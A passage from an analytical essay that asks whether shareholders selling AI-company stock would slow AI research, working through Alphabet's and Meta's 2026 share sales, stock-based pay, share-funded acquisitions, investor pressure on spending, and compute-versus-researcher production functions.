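The program would sell Class C shares, a new type without votes. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026), the company created them partly to raise money without diluting the votes of existing shares. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's holding companies have about 56% of the votes. At $625 a share, Meta could sell more than $400 billion of Class A shares before these companies lost their majority. EconoTimes also reports that Meta said in a filing that it might need to raise hundreds of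 billions of dollars over several years. Selling Class C shares instead would let Meta raise that much without Zuckerberg losing control.

The table shows how much money each part had brought in.

| Company | What it sold | Size | Cash received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Ordinary shares through banks | $20.7bn | June 2026 |
| Alphabet | Ordinary shares to Berkshire | $10bn | June 2026 |
| Alphabet | Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $19.3bn | June 2026 |
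| Alphabet | At-the-market program | up to $40bn | probably $12.4bn by the end of September |
| Meta | Forward sale of Class A shares | $25bn | none at first, about $24.9bn by November 2027 |
| Meta | Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $12.5bn | when the sale closes |
| Meta | Possible at-the-market program | up to $60bn | none |

### Funding a company without knowing it

In an at-the-market program, a company sells new shares on the secondary market, where investors usually buy existing shares from each other. Bloomberg's *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending* (2026) describes Alphabet's program as selling shares "directly into the open market from time to time". A saver who places an ordinary order through a broker could therefore be buying from Alphabet without knowing it.

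This probably didn't happen often. At September's pace of about $11 billion a day, investors would have traded about $700 billion of Alphabet's Class A shares in the third quarter. Even if all of the $12.4 billion of new shares were Class A, they would be less than 2% of that total. On average, less than $20 of a $1,000 purchase would have gone to Alphabet.

But it makes little difference whether a particular buyer gets a new share or an old one. Suppose Alphabet is selling a million new shares, and a saver happens to get three. If the saver hadn't placed an order, another investor would have bought those three, and Alphabet would still have sold its million. The saver's order matters because it adds to the total demand for Alphabet shares, and it would add just as much if the saver bought old shares from a pension fund.

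At-the-market programs make a company's funding more sensitive to demand for its shares, because the company can sell more when the price is high and stop when it is low. The price can matter for months, whereas in an underwritten offering it matters mainly around the day of the sale.

When a company issues ordinary shares, index funds that weight companies by market value also eventually have to hold more of them. Alphabet sold about $43 billion of ordinary shares between June and September, roughly 1% of its market value. A saver with $60 of Alphabet in an index fund would therefore have put about 60 cents into new shares, which the fund would have paid for by holding slightly less of everything else.

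### What a lower share price costs the company

People who own existing shares affect the price of new ones, because nobody will pay $625 for a new Meta share if they can buy an identical existing one for $619. Meta first planned to raise $22.5 billion by selling 36 million new Class A shares at $625 each. If the price had been 1% lower, Meta would have raised $225 million less, or it would have had to sell about 36.4 million shares, 1% more, to raise the full amount.

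In the first case, Meta has less money to spend. In the second, it has the same amount, and its existing shareholders bear the cost through dilution. They would hardly notice, because the extra 364,000 shares are only about 0.015% of Meta's roughly 2.5 billion.

At $625 a share, Meta is worth about $1.6 trillion, so a 1% fall in its share price would lower its value by about $16 billion. With the price impact of 0.5 estimated earlier, investors would have to permanently sell about $31 billion of shares to cause that fall. Each dollar of shares they sold would then reduce the amount Meta raises in this offering by about 0.7 cents, if Meta didn't issue more shares to make up the difference.

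The general relationship, for a company that sells a fixed number of shares, is

$$\text{extra cash} = \frac{\text{new shares}}{\text{existing shares}} \times \text{rise in market value}.$$

Alphabet's share sales up to September came to about 1.5% of its market value. If its market value had been $1 higher throughout, selling the same number of shares would have brought in about 1.5 cents more. This is close to the pass-through of 1 cent a year suggested for Alphabet in the previous section, but it doesn't strongly support that figure. Alphabet announced its sales in dollars, so at a slightly lower price it might have issued more shares to raise the same amount. But a higher price could also make managers more willing to sell shares, which the formula leaves out.

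Even a large fall in Alphabet's share price adds little dilution. 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) reports that Alphabet's Class A shares fell to $290.91 after its October results. If $27.6 billion of the at-the-market program was still unsold, Alphabet would need to issue about 95 million shares to raise it at that price, compared with about 78 million at June's price of $355.20. The 18% fall from June's price would dilute existing shareholders by an extra 0.14% of the company. No plausible divestment movement would lower the price by nearly as much, so I expect dilution alone to have little effect on Alphabet's decisions.

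### Would someone else have bought the shares?

Suppose a saver plans to buy $1,000 of shares in Alphabet's June offering but decides against it. Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026) reports that investors ordered more than the $30 billion of shares the company had planned to sell through banks. The banks would therefore give the saver's shares to another investor whose order they would otherwise have cut, and Alphabet would still get the $1,000.

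If the saver doesn't buy $1,000 of new shares, the share price still falls slightly, but only by as much as if they hadn't bought $1,000 of old shares. So if Alphabet will raise a fixed amount whatever happens, buying its new shares is no worse than buying its old ones.

Meta's bond sales show something similar on a larger scale. In April 2026, investors placed up to $96 billion of orders for Meta's bonds, down from about $125 billion in its previous sale, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026). Meta still sold $25 billion of bonds, but paid higher risk premiums on nearly all of them. Losing some potential lenders raised its borrowing costs without stopping the sale. The comparison is imperfect because Meta had sold $30 billion the previous time and might have sold more in April if demand had been stronger.

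The displacement argument is weaker when the size of the offering depends on demand. Alphabet first planned to sell $30 billion but sold about $35 billion when it set the prices, so at least some of the extra orders probably led to extra funding. Suppose investors had ordered $105 billion of shares (an invented figure), $75 billion more than Alphabet had planned to sell. If those extra orders caused the whole $5 billion increase, each extra dollar of orders brought in about 7 cents on average, several times the effect of a higher price alone.

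The banks' options added about another $5.2 billion. Banks usually sell the extra shares to investors at the start and decide afterward where to get them. If the share price rises above the offering price, they use the option and buy new shares from the company. If it falls below, they can buy old shares more cheaply on the exchange, and the company gets nothing for the extra ones. The price of old shares in the days after an offering can therefore determine whether the company receives billions of dollars. But a saver's $1,000 would change the outcome only if the price were almost exactly at the offering price, which is very unlikely.

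Alphabet could also have borrowed the money, in any of six major currencies, or drawn on the $127 billion in cash and securities it held at the end of March. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, presented the share sale as a way to keep the company's finances flexible, alongside its operating cash and debt. If the offering had gone badly, Alphabet would probably have borrowed more or used its reserves before it canceled many data centers. So only part of the extra 7 cents from shareholders in the example would become extra investment.

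All of this assumes that investors want more shares than the company is selling. A company that can barely find enough investors may be unable to replace one who stays away, and it might then lose the full amount that investor would have paid. If the sale needs a minimum sum to go ahead, the company might lose even more, because the whole sale could fail. This is more likely at a young private company than at Alphabet or Meta.

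### Buyers who attract other buyers

Some buyers may bring in more than their own money by persuading others to invest. In Alphabet's case, the most likely example is Berkshire, which has a reputation for careful investing. Alphabet announced Berkshire's $10 billion purchase at the same time as the public offering, and an investor who was unsure about Alphabet's spending might have taken this as a sign that the shares were worth buying.

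The strong demand for the offering is consistent with this, but we would also see it if investors had wanted the shares all along. In that case, Berkshire mostly took the place of other buyers, and Alphabet could have sold most of Berkshire's $10 billion in shares to the public. The prices don't show which explanation is right either. Berkshire paid $351.81 for each Class A share and $348.20 for each Class C share (The Daily Hodl, 2026), about 1% less than the public paid. That saved it about $100 million, which could be a reward for lending its name to the sale. But Alphabet announced Berkshire's price a day before it set the public one, so the difference may only reflect a change in the market price.

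Meta also had early support from the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which indicated that they might buy up to $5 billion of its Class A shares. Meta then increased the offering from $22.5 billion to $25 billion. Other investors may have found this less persuasive than Berkshire's purchase, because the indications weren't binding and chip companies benefit when Meta has more money to spend on chips.

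I think Berkshire likely attracted at least some additional money, though probably much less than its own $10 billion, because Alphabet was already well known. An ordinary saver attracts essentially none, because other investors don't see a $1,000 order. A large fund that publicly refuses to buy could have more influence, though less if it says its reasons are moral.

### Stock market debuts

When a company first lists on a stock exchange, it often sells new shares, and its early investors may sell some of their existing ones. Here too, a buyer displaces other investors, and a popular listing can attract orders for far more shares than are on sale.

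The AI developers outside the four large companies are in different positions. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also builds rockets and satellites, so money from its new shares wouldn't all go to AI. In November 2026, Anthropic filed an amended S-1, the form companies use to register shares for sale to the public in the United States. OpenAI has raised most of its money from private investors.

Buying new shares in a company like Anthropic or OpenAI probably funds AI research more directly than buying new shares in Alphabet, because AI is nearly the company's whole business and it has no advertising profits to draw on. Savers who avoid Alphabet may still help pay for these stock market debuts, since index funds may buy the shares once the companies qualify for their indexes. Alphabet's shareholders also already have a small indirect stake in two of the developers. 凤凰网 reports that Alphabet gained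 $99 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on its investments in companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic, then lost $8.7 billion on such investments in the third.

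## How else can a high share price help a company's AI work?

A company can pay researchers with its shares or use them to buy another company, without first selling them to the public. The share price may also influence managers even when their company needs no money, because they answer to shareholders and usually own shares themselves.

### Paying researchers in shares

The large AI companies pay many of their employees partly in stock awards. In a typical award, the company promises an engineer a set number of shares and hands them over in installments, often over four years, as long as the engineer stays. According to the companies' annual reports, stock pay in 2024 cost Alphabet about $23 billion, Amazon about $22 billion and Meta about $17 billion. It cost Microsoft about $12 billion in the year that ended in June 2025. These figures cover all employees, most of whom don't do AI research.

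A company often sets a stock award in dollars and then converts it into shares at a recent price. If the price falls before the conversion, the company has to grant more shares to deliver the same dollar amount, while a fall after the conversion makes the award worth less.

Suppose Alphabet offers an engineer an award of $1 million. At $350 a share, that is 2,857 shares. If the price is 1% lower when Alphabet converts the award to shares, the engineer gets 2,886 shares, which are still worth $1 million. If Alphabet gave out $23 billion of awards a year at that lower price, it would issue about 660,000 extra shares, diluting existing shareholders by only 0.005%.

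If the price falls 1% after the conversion, the engineer still has 2,857 shares, but they are worth $990,000. That is a loss of $2,500 a year over four years, which makes a rival's offer slightly more attractive. But with a price impact of 0.5, investors would have to permanently sell about $86 billion of Alphabet shares to cause a 1% fall. The $10 billion movement from the earlier examples would cost the engineer about $300 a year, which is too little to make most people change jobs.

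A lower share price could even leave the company with more cash, as it can with buybacks, which is the opposite of what a worried saver would want. Suppose employees are still owed shares equal to 2% of the company. Each dollar of lost market value then costs them 2 cents, and if the company makes up a tenth of that in cash, it spends 0.2 cents. But when employees receive their shares, companies often keep some of them back and pay the employees' taxes in cash, and a lower share price shrinks that bill. If the company does this and the tax rate is 40%, it saves 0.8 cents.

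There is little sign that a fall in share price has caused AI researchers to leave any of the four companies. Meta is the best test, because its shares lost about three quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022. Two of the researchers behind Llama, Meta's language model, left in 2023 to help found the French AI company Mistral. By then, though, Meta's shares had more than doubled from their low, and a founder's stake in a new company can be worth far more than a stock award.

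AI spending can also lower a company's share price. Wealth Professional's *Meta’s AI spending spree triggers biggest stock drop since 2022* reports that in October 2025, Meta's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading after the company warned of higher costs, including pay for AI experts it had just hired. Competition for researchers may well limit AI progress, but a small change in one company's share price has little effect on which company hires them.

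### Buying companies with shares

In June 2026, SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, for $60 billion. It paid entirely in its own shares, according to Lazarus (2026, *SpaceX’ surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition*). The contract fixed the dollar value, and the number of shares depended on SpaceX's average share price over the seven trading days before the deal closed.

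At the mid-June price of $192.46, $60 billion equaled about 312 million SpaceX shares. The shares then fell, and by early August they were roughly 50% below their peak (Fortune, 2026). They had partly recovered to $136.20 when the deal closed, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. At that price, $60 billion equaled about 440 million shares. SpaceX still acquired Cursor, but the additional shares shifted about 1% of SpaceX from existing shareholders to Cursor's owners.

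Lazarus writes that the deal in theory cost Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, almost nothing, because the shares had gained more than $60 billion since SpaceX went public. This is misleading because SpaceX gave up shares worth $60 billion, which it might otherwise have sold to investors for cash. Paying in shares is a bargain only if the shares are overpriced. Franco Granda, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told Lazarus that "the higher the stock runs, the cheaper the deal feels", an easier claim to defend, about how the price affects managers.

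Being able to pay for Cursor in shares still mattered to SpaceX. The company raised $86.2 billion when it went public and plans up to $88 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Paying in cash would have used about 70% of the money it raised. The purchase may also help AI research directly, because SpaceX expects data from Cursor's users to improve the training of its Grok models.

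A deal for a fixed number of shares is more likely to fail if the buyer's share price falls. In July 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, agreed to buy the data center company Core Scientific for 0.1235 CoreWeave shares per Core Scientific share. The offer was initially worth about $9 billion, but a 26% fall in CoreWeave's shares cut it to $6.7 billion, according to Hedgeweek. The contract had no collar, a clause that adjusts the terms when the buyer's share price moves too far. Two Seas, a hedge fund that owned over 6% of Core Scientific, opposed the deal mainly for this reason.

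Core Scientific's shareholders rejected CoreWeave's offer on October 30, 2025. Bloomberg's *Core Scientific Investors Spurn CoreWeave Takeover in Vote* (2025) gives share prices after the vote as $130.47 for CoreWeave and $22.02 for Core Scientific. At those prices, the offer was worth about $16.11 per Core Scientific share. CoreWeave's share price would have had to be 37% higher for the offer to match Core Scientific's market price.

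CoreWeave's takeover of Core Scientific might have failed even if CoreWeave's share price had been higher. Axios' *Pro Rata* (2025) suggests that Core Scientific's shareholders were so optimistic about AI that they might have refused almost any price. If so, a general rise in AI shares wouldn't have helped CoreWeave much, because it would have made Core Scientific more expensive too. A high share price helps a buyer most when it is high compared with the target's.

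A failed takeover may also have little effect on the pace of AI research. Core Scientific kept its data centers, and CoreWeave (2025) said the two companies would continue to work together, so the vote affected who would own the data centers more than how they would be used.

The large AI companies have less need to pay for acquisitions in shares. They have usually paid cash for their biggest recent ones, including Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the game company Activision Blizzard and Alphabet's $32 billion deal for the security company Wiz. They may pay in shares more often if they run short of cash, but a 0.12% change in share price would make a difference of only $12 million on a $10 billion deal.

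### When Meta cut its spending

Managers might also spend less on AI because shareholders are unhappy, even if the company has plenty of money. Meta is the clearest example. In October 2022, the investment firm Altimeter Capital published an open letter asking Meta to cut staff costs by at least 20% and yearly capital expenditure by at least $5 billion. A few days later, Meta reported falling revenue and forecast capital expenditure of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023. Its shares fell by about a quarter in one day.

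Two weeks later, Meta announced 11,000 layoffs and lowered the top of its planned spending range to $37 billion. In February 2023, it cut the range to $30–33 billion, and it eventually spent about $28 billion. Meta wasn't short of cash. It had bought back about $28 billion of its own shares in 2022 and had just approved another $40 billion of buybacks.

Meta therefore spent about $8.5 billion less than the middle of its original range. Its market value had fallen by more than $800 billion since the 2021 peak, so it cut about 1 cent of spending for each dollar of lost value. The cut was about 10 cents per dollar if we count only the loss of about $85 billion on the day after the results. Both figures probably overstate the effect of the share price, because advertising revenue was falling, which is a good reason to cut spending at any share price, and Meta said it was switching to a cheaper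 data center design.

The cuts also didn't fall mainly on AI. When chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced the layoffs, he said Meta would move resources toward a few priorities, including the AI that recommends posts to users. Investor pressure can shrink a company and still leave more of its budget for AI.

### The share falls of 2025 and 2026

Meta, by contrast, kept raising its spending plans when investors punished it for spending on AI. In October 2025, Zuckerberg warned that Meta would have to spend even more the next year and told analysts, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting". Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) reports that the warning sent Meta's shares plunging. Meta still planned to spend almost twice as much in 2026 as it had in 2025. Its shares fell another 8% on July 30, 2026, according to Semafor's *Meta plunges on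 AI spending scrutiny* (2026), and in October it raised the bottom of its spending range by $5 billion.

Ingham (2026) reports in *Meta loses $124bn in value* that Meta's market value fell in late October in reaction to its AI spending plans. Meta responded to the lower share price by selling shares, and priced the $37.5 billion sale on October 26.

The other companies also reported results that month. Subhani's *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares dropped by as much as 13%. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian article, gives the initial reactions for the other three. The November figures in the table come from 方's *Meta擴大AI資本支出衝擊現金流 股價收跌3.27%* (2026), a Taiwanese report on a day when most large technology shares fell.

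| Company | Fall after October results | Fall on November 19 | Spending plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | up to 13% | 3.5% | kept at up to $205bn |
| Amazon | about 7% in after-hours trading | no figure | about $220bn, up from $200bn earlier in the year |
| Meta | about 10% within about a week | 3.3% | bottom of the range raised to $135bn |
| Microsoft | 0.2% | 1.8% | lowered from $175bn to $170bn |

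Microsoft was the only company to lower its spending plan, and its shares had barely moved. The company expects its spending to grow faster when delayed computing capacity from outside suppliers arrives in the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026).

This is only weak evidence that share prices don't matter, because the companies announced these plans with their results, before they could see how investors would react. Their plans for 2027 will be a better test. But Meta had three months to respond to the July fall and a year to respond to the one before it, and it raised its spending both times.

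Subhani attributes this to managers seeing computing power as the main source of competitive advantage in AI. Such managers may worry more about falling behind rivals than about a year of unhappy shareholders. In 2022, by contrast, investors complained largely about Meta's spending on virtual reality, where few rivals were racing to keep up.

Investor pressure may influence what companies build more than how much they spend. In July 2026, Microsoft and Meta both reported lower free cash flow, but Microsoft's shares rose because its cloud business was growing quickly, according to CTech. Semafor reports that Zuckerberg suggested renting out some of Meta's computing power to raise revenue. If Meta rented out chips that its researchers would otherwise have used, investor pressure would slow its AI research without reducing its capital expenditure.

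### Price falls that carry no news

All of these drops in share price came with news or fears about profits. When Meta's shares dropped in 2022, managers could reasonably conclude that many well-informed investors thought its projects would lose money. They might have canceled some of those projects even if they didn't care about the share price. But a saver who sells because AI might be dangerous tells managers nothing about whether a data center will be profitable.

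Managers would also struggle to notice the sale. Selling $10 billion of shares would lower Alphabet's share price by about 0.12%, while on November 19 the price fell almost 30 times as much. Even if managers noticed the smaller fall, they would find no business reason for it.

A movement that explains its reasons in public could get more attention. Much of its effect would then come from its message, which it could send without selling shares.

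### What executives gain or lose

Davies and Van Wesep (2018) argue in *The unintended consequences of divestment* that chief executives who are paid in shares often have a reason to resist a divestment campaign. Suppose an executive gets $10 million of shares every year, and divestment lowers the price by 1%. The executive now gets about 1% more shares. The company's profits haven't changed, so the extra shares bring extra dividends, and if the discount later disappears, the executive can sell all the shares at the full price.

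Executives do lose money on shares that they already own and want to sell soon. To see which effect is larger, Davies and Van Wesep examined the executives who ran companies likely to be targeted for divestment in 2015. Even large changes in share prices would not have affected the wealth of most of these executives. A large majority of the others would have gained from divestment.

An earlier version of the paper, Davies and Van Wesep (2015), in *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment*, gives a condition for when a campaign can change an executive's mind. Let $D$ be the market value that the company would regain if it gave in and the ethical investors came back, and let $m$ be the profit it would lose by giving in. The executive's pay rises by $\delta_1$ for each dollar of market value in the near future and by $\delta_2$ for each dollar of eventual profit. Giving in pays only if

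$$(D-m)\,\delta_1 \ge m\,\delta_2.$$

For the $10 billion movement against Alphabet, $D$ is about $5 billion. If slowing AI research cost Alphabet $1 billion of profit, an executive would gain by giving in as long as their pay depended at most four times as strongly on eventual profit as on the near-term share price. If the slowdown cost more than $5 billion, giving in would lower both the share price and profits. Alphabet is spending about $200 billion this year, mostly on AI, so its managers almost certainly expect a serious slowdown to cost more than $5 billion.

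The model leaves out bad publicity, which may affect executives more than a small change in their wealth. It also describes investors who promise to buy the shares again if the company changes. A saver who sells quietly makes no such promise, so managers have nothing to gain by changing the company.

Zuckerberg doesn't fit the model well, because he takes a salary of $1 and gets no stock awards. His wealth is mostly in Meta shares he already owns, so a lower price still makes him poorer, at least on paper.

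### Founders who can't be outvoted

Unhappy shareholders can usually threaten to replace the board or to sell the company to a buyer who would replace it. These threats are much weaker at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes, and at Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a narrow majority of the votes. Amazon and Microsoft have one vote per share and no majority owner, so their managers have more reason to worry about these threats.

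The share price can still affect a founder who has voting control. Zuckerberg already had a majority of the votes in 2022, when he made large cuts. Other shareholders can also sue. According to 方, Meta has paused its plan to issue nonvoting Class C shares because of a shareholder lawsuit in Delaware.

### Which route matters most

For the four large AI companies, pressure on managers is probably the strongest of these routes, and it is most likely to matter at Meta. In these examples, Meta is the only one of the four that clearly cut its plans after its share price collapsed, and it now depends on investors for new money. But Meta made those cuts only after its shares had fallen by about three quarters and while its revenue was shrinking, and it has since raised its spending after smaller falls. Ethical selling on any plausible scale would have much less effect.

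Takeovers matter more for a company like SpaceX, which has highly valued shares and not enough spare cash for everything it wants to buy. Avoiding the four large AI companies doesn't reduce that effect, and could slightly increase it if the saver's new fund holds SpaceX.

Stock pay involves the most money each year at the four companies, but it probably affects their research budgets the least, because the extra pay and the lower tax bill have opposite effects. None of these routes justifies raising the earlier estimates of pass-through by much. Those estimates came mostly from how much companies invested when their share prices changed, so they already include any investment that managers made or canceled to please shareholders.

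## Would more money speed up AI research?

A company can spend more on AI research by hiring researchers or buying computing power for their experiments. But good researchers and advanced chips are both scarce, and neither helps much without good ideas to test.

Most AI research needs chips, researchers' time and ideas all at once. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model would learn more if it saw its easiest training texts first. To test this, she trains one small model on texts in random order and another on texts sorted by difficulty, then compares them. If sorting helps, she repeats the test with larger models, because many tricks that improve a small model do nothing for a large one. More chips would let her finish sooner or run several tests at once, but they wouldn't help if she had no time to write the code or no ideas left to test.

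### When one input holds back the rest

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs produces. A common one for AI research is

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where $K$ is the computing power for experiments, $L$ is the researchers' labor, $\gamma$ is the weight on computing power, and $F$ is the research effort that results. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is high, researchers can make up for a lack of chips, for example by planning their experiments more carefully. If it is close to zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power, and any chips beyond that sit idle.

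The table shows how research effort changes when a lab gets more computing power but no more researchers. The lab starts with one unit of each, and $\gamma$ is 0.5.

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the computing power | Ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 times the effort | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.1 | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |

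In the last row, researchers are a bottleneck. Doubling the lab's computing power adds 8% to its effort, and increasing it further, from double to ten times the original amount, adds almost nothing because there are too few researchers to use the extra chips.

Shareholders cause much smaller changes than these. For a lab that starts balanced, 1% more computing power adds about 0.5% to research effort in every row of the table. If the lab uses extra money to get 1% more of both inputs, its effort rises by 1% whatever the elasticity is. So the elasticity matters most when money can buy one input but not the other.

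### Can researchers and chips replace each other?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity for four AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and China's DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If chips can easily replace people, the developers should have used much more computing power per employee as a result.

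Whitfill and Wu's estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers was 2.58. But AI models grew enormously over the same years, so a realistic experiment needed far more computing power than before. Whitfill and Wu tried another version, in which research depends on how many experiments a developer can run on models close in size to its best ones. The elasticity was then −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, this estimate means that a developer that hired more researchers without running more of these large experiments would make no extra progress.

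The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a serious problem for the version with large experiments, because the assumption makes the number of those experiments constant. The version with raw computing power has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for model size shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

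A newer model falls between the two results. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the equation

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labor}^{0.55} \times \text{research computing power}^{0.45},$$

which has an elasticity of 1. Doubling computing power alone speeds up progress by 37%, doubling labor alone speeds it up by 46%, and doubling both doubles it. Tadepalli takes the equation from Ryan Greenblatt, who published it in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The exponents look like a reasonable judgment more than a measurement, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes experts as disagreeing wildly about how far software progress depends on computing power.

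*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four possible bottlenecks in AI research: human labor, and computing power for running experiments, for running AI agents that do research, and for training the final models. Three of the four are computing power, so whether more money would speed up research depends largely on whether it can buy more computing power.

### Buying chips when supply is short

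A lack of money probably isn't limiting the supply of computing power at the moment. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, describes how Anthropic paid for its expansion. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, although its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since put up nearly $50 billion for the company's expansion, with about $34.5 billion for slightly more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and $15.2 billion for data centers that can power 1.43 gigawatts of equipment.

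Lenders charged more where they depended on Anthropic itself. The chip company Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip loans, and most of that debt pays 5.75%. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such promise, is last in line for repayment, and pays 8.5%. Still, if a company with Anthropic's revenue could borrow this much, Alphabet or Amazon is unlikely to run out of lenders first. This one successful case is good evidence about lending in 2026, but it doesn't show that lenders will stay this generous.

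Physical supplies are harder to get. An AI chip is useless until a packaging plant joins the processor to stacks of very fast memory, and only a few companies can do the packaging or make the memory. New plants take years to build. The data center also needs transformers, other power equipment, and a connection to an electricity grid that may not have enough capacity. Epoch AI points out that a site with power isn't interchangeable with empty land, because a developer may have spent years getting its permits and grid connection. Anthropic's data centers are spread over five sites partly for this reason.

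The International Energy Agency lists the same shortages. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency expects data centers to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double the current amount, with grid delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment holding back growth. In places such as Texas and Northern Virginia, developers have planned far more data centers than the grid can now support. Microsoft lowered its spending plan in October because of late deliveries, not a lack of money.

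The supply of AI chips is still growing fast. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. But chipmakers decided on much of that growth years ago. To estimate their own effect, a shareholder needs to know how much supply responds to one more dollar of demand.

Suppose buyers spend $100 billion a year on AI chips, and one company adds $1 billion. If chipmakers can't produce any more, the price rises by 1%. The company gets its chips, but every one of them would otherwise have gone to another buyer, and the chipmakers keep the extra $1 billion. If chipmakers respond to a 1% higher price by producing $\varepsilon$% more chips, and other buyers keep spending the same number of dollars, then

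$$\text{fraction of extra spending that becomes extra chips} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The fraction is 20% with a response of 0.25, which seems plausible within a year, and 80% with a response of 4, after chipmakers and power companies have had several years to expand. Nobody has measured these responses for AI chips, so both are rough guesses. The fractions also assume that buyers compete on price. A chipmaker that keeps its prices stable and rations its chips might not sell any more of them to a buyer with more money.

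Research can grow somewhat faster than the chip supply by taking chips from other uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Others use the rest for tasks like recommending videos and choosing advertisements, and some would give up their chips if the price rose enough.

### How much computing power goes to research?

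Anthropic has the best public figures because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Research and training also took up most of its computing spending in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

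The fraction is almost certainly lower at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. They also use chips to run search engines, social networks and advertising systems, and all except Meta rent out computing power on a large scale. Epoch AI tries to separate the computing power that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use from what the rest of each company uses, but it warns that the separation is imprecise because, for example, DeepMind's research may also improve Google's other products.

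Some of the computing power that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out is also used for AI research. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's main suppliers, and Microsoft is one of OpenAI's. So a data center that Amazon counts as serving a customer may be used to train Anthropic's next model.

For a rough estimate, suppose a large AI company uses 40% of its new computing power for its own AI models, and half of that for research. Suppose it also rents 20% to other AI developers, which use 60% of it for research. Then the research fraction is

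$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.32.$$

A reasonable guess is 0.3, though anything from 0.15 to 0.5 seems possible. The figure is probably lower at a company that builds mainly for advertising or ordinary cloud customers. It could rise quickly if a company moved chips from customers to researchers, which it can do without spending more.

Because rented computing power is important to AI research, a company that outbids another for it can also slow research down. If Microsoft pays more for chips to run office software, and Anthropic gets fewer chips as a result, AI research as a whole could slow. A shareholder who feared that helping Microsoft would speed up research would then have helped to slow it.

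Some of this research does not make models more capable. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that share is typical, most extra money for computing power goes to the research that worried savers want to slow.

### Competing for researchers

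Competition for AI researchers drew wide attention in the summer of 2025, when Meta was building a new AI lab. Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the effort. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, had accepted a package worth about $250 million over four years.

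Even $250 million is only about 16 hours of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026. It makes sense for a company spending that much on chips to pay a great deal for someone who can use them slightly better. If Meta spends $20 billion a year on training and experiments, a researcher who finds a way to train models with 1% less computing power would save it about $200 million a year.

These offers gave Meta a strong team within a few months, but they added very few new researchers to the field. Most of the well-known hires came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple, so Meta largely gained researchers that other companies lost. At least two researchers returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta.

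Moving researchers between companies can still affect total progress. A researcher who was short of chips might get more done at a company that has plenty. People also take ideas with them, which can save their new colleagues months of failed experiments. But a move can break up a team that worked well together, and a company that fears losing people may stop sharing results even between its own teams.

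High pay increases the number of AI researchers over time. Physicists and financial traders can retrain within months or a year, and students choose their subjects partly by what they expect to earn. But these people respond mostly to the general level of pay in AI, which a slightly larger budget at one company barely changes. In the short run, the larger budget probably does more to raise pay than to add researchers.

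### Are ideas the real limit?

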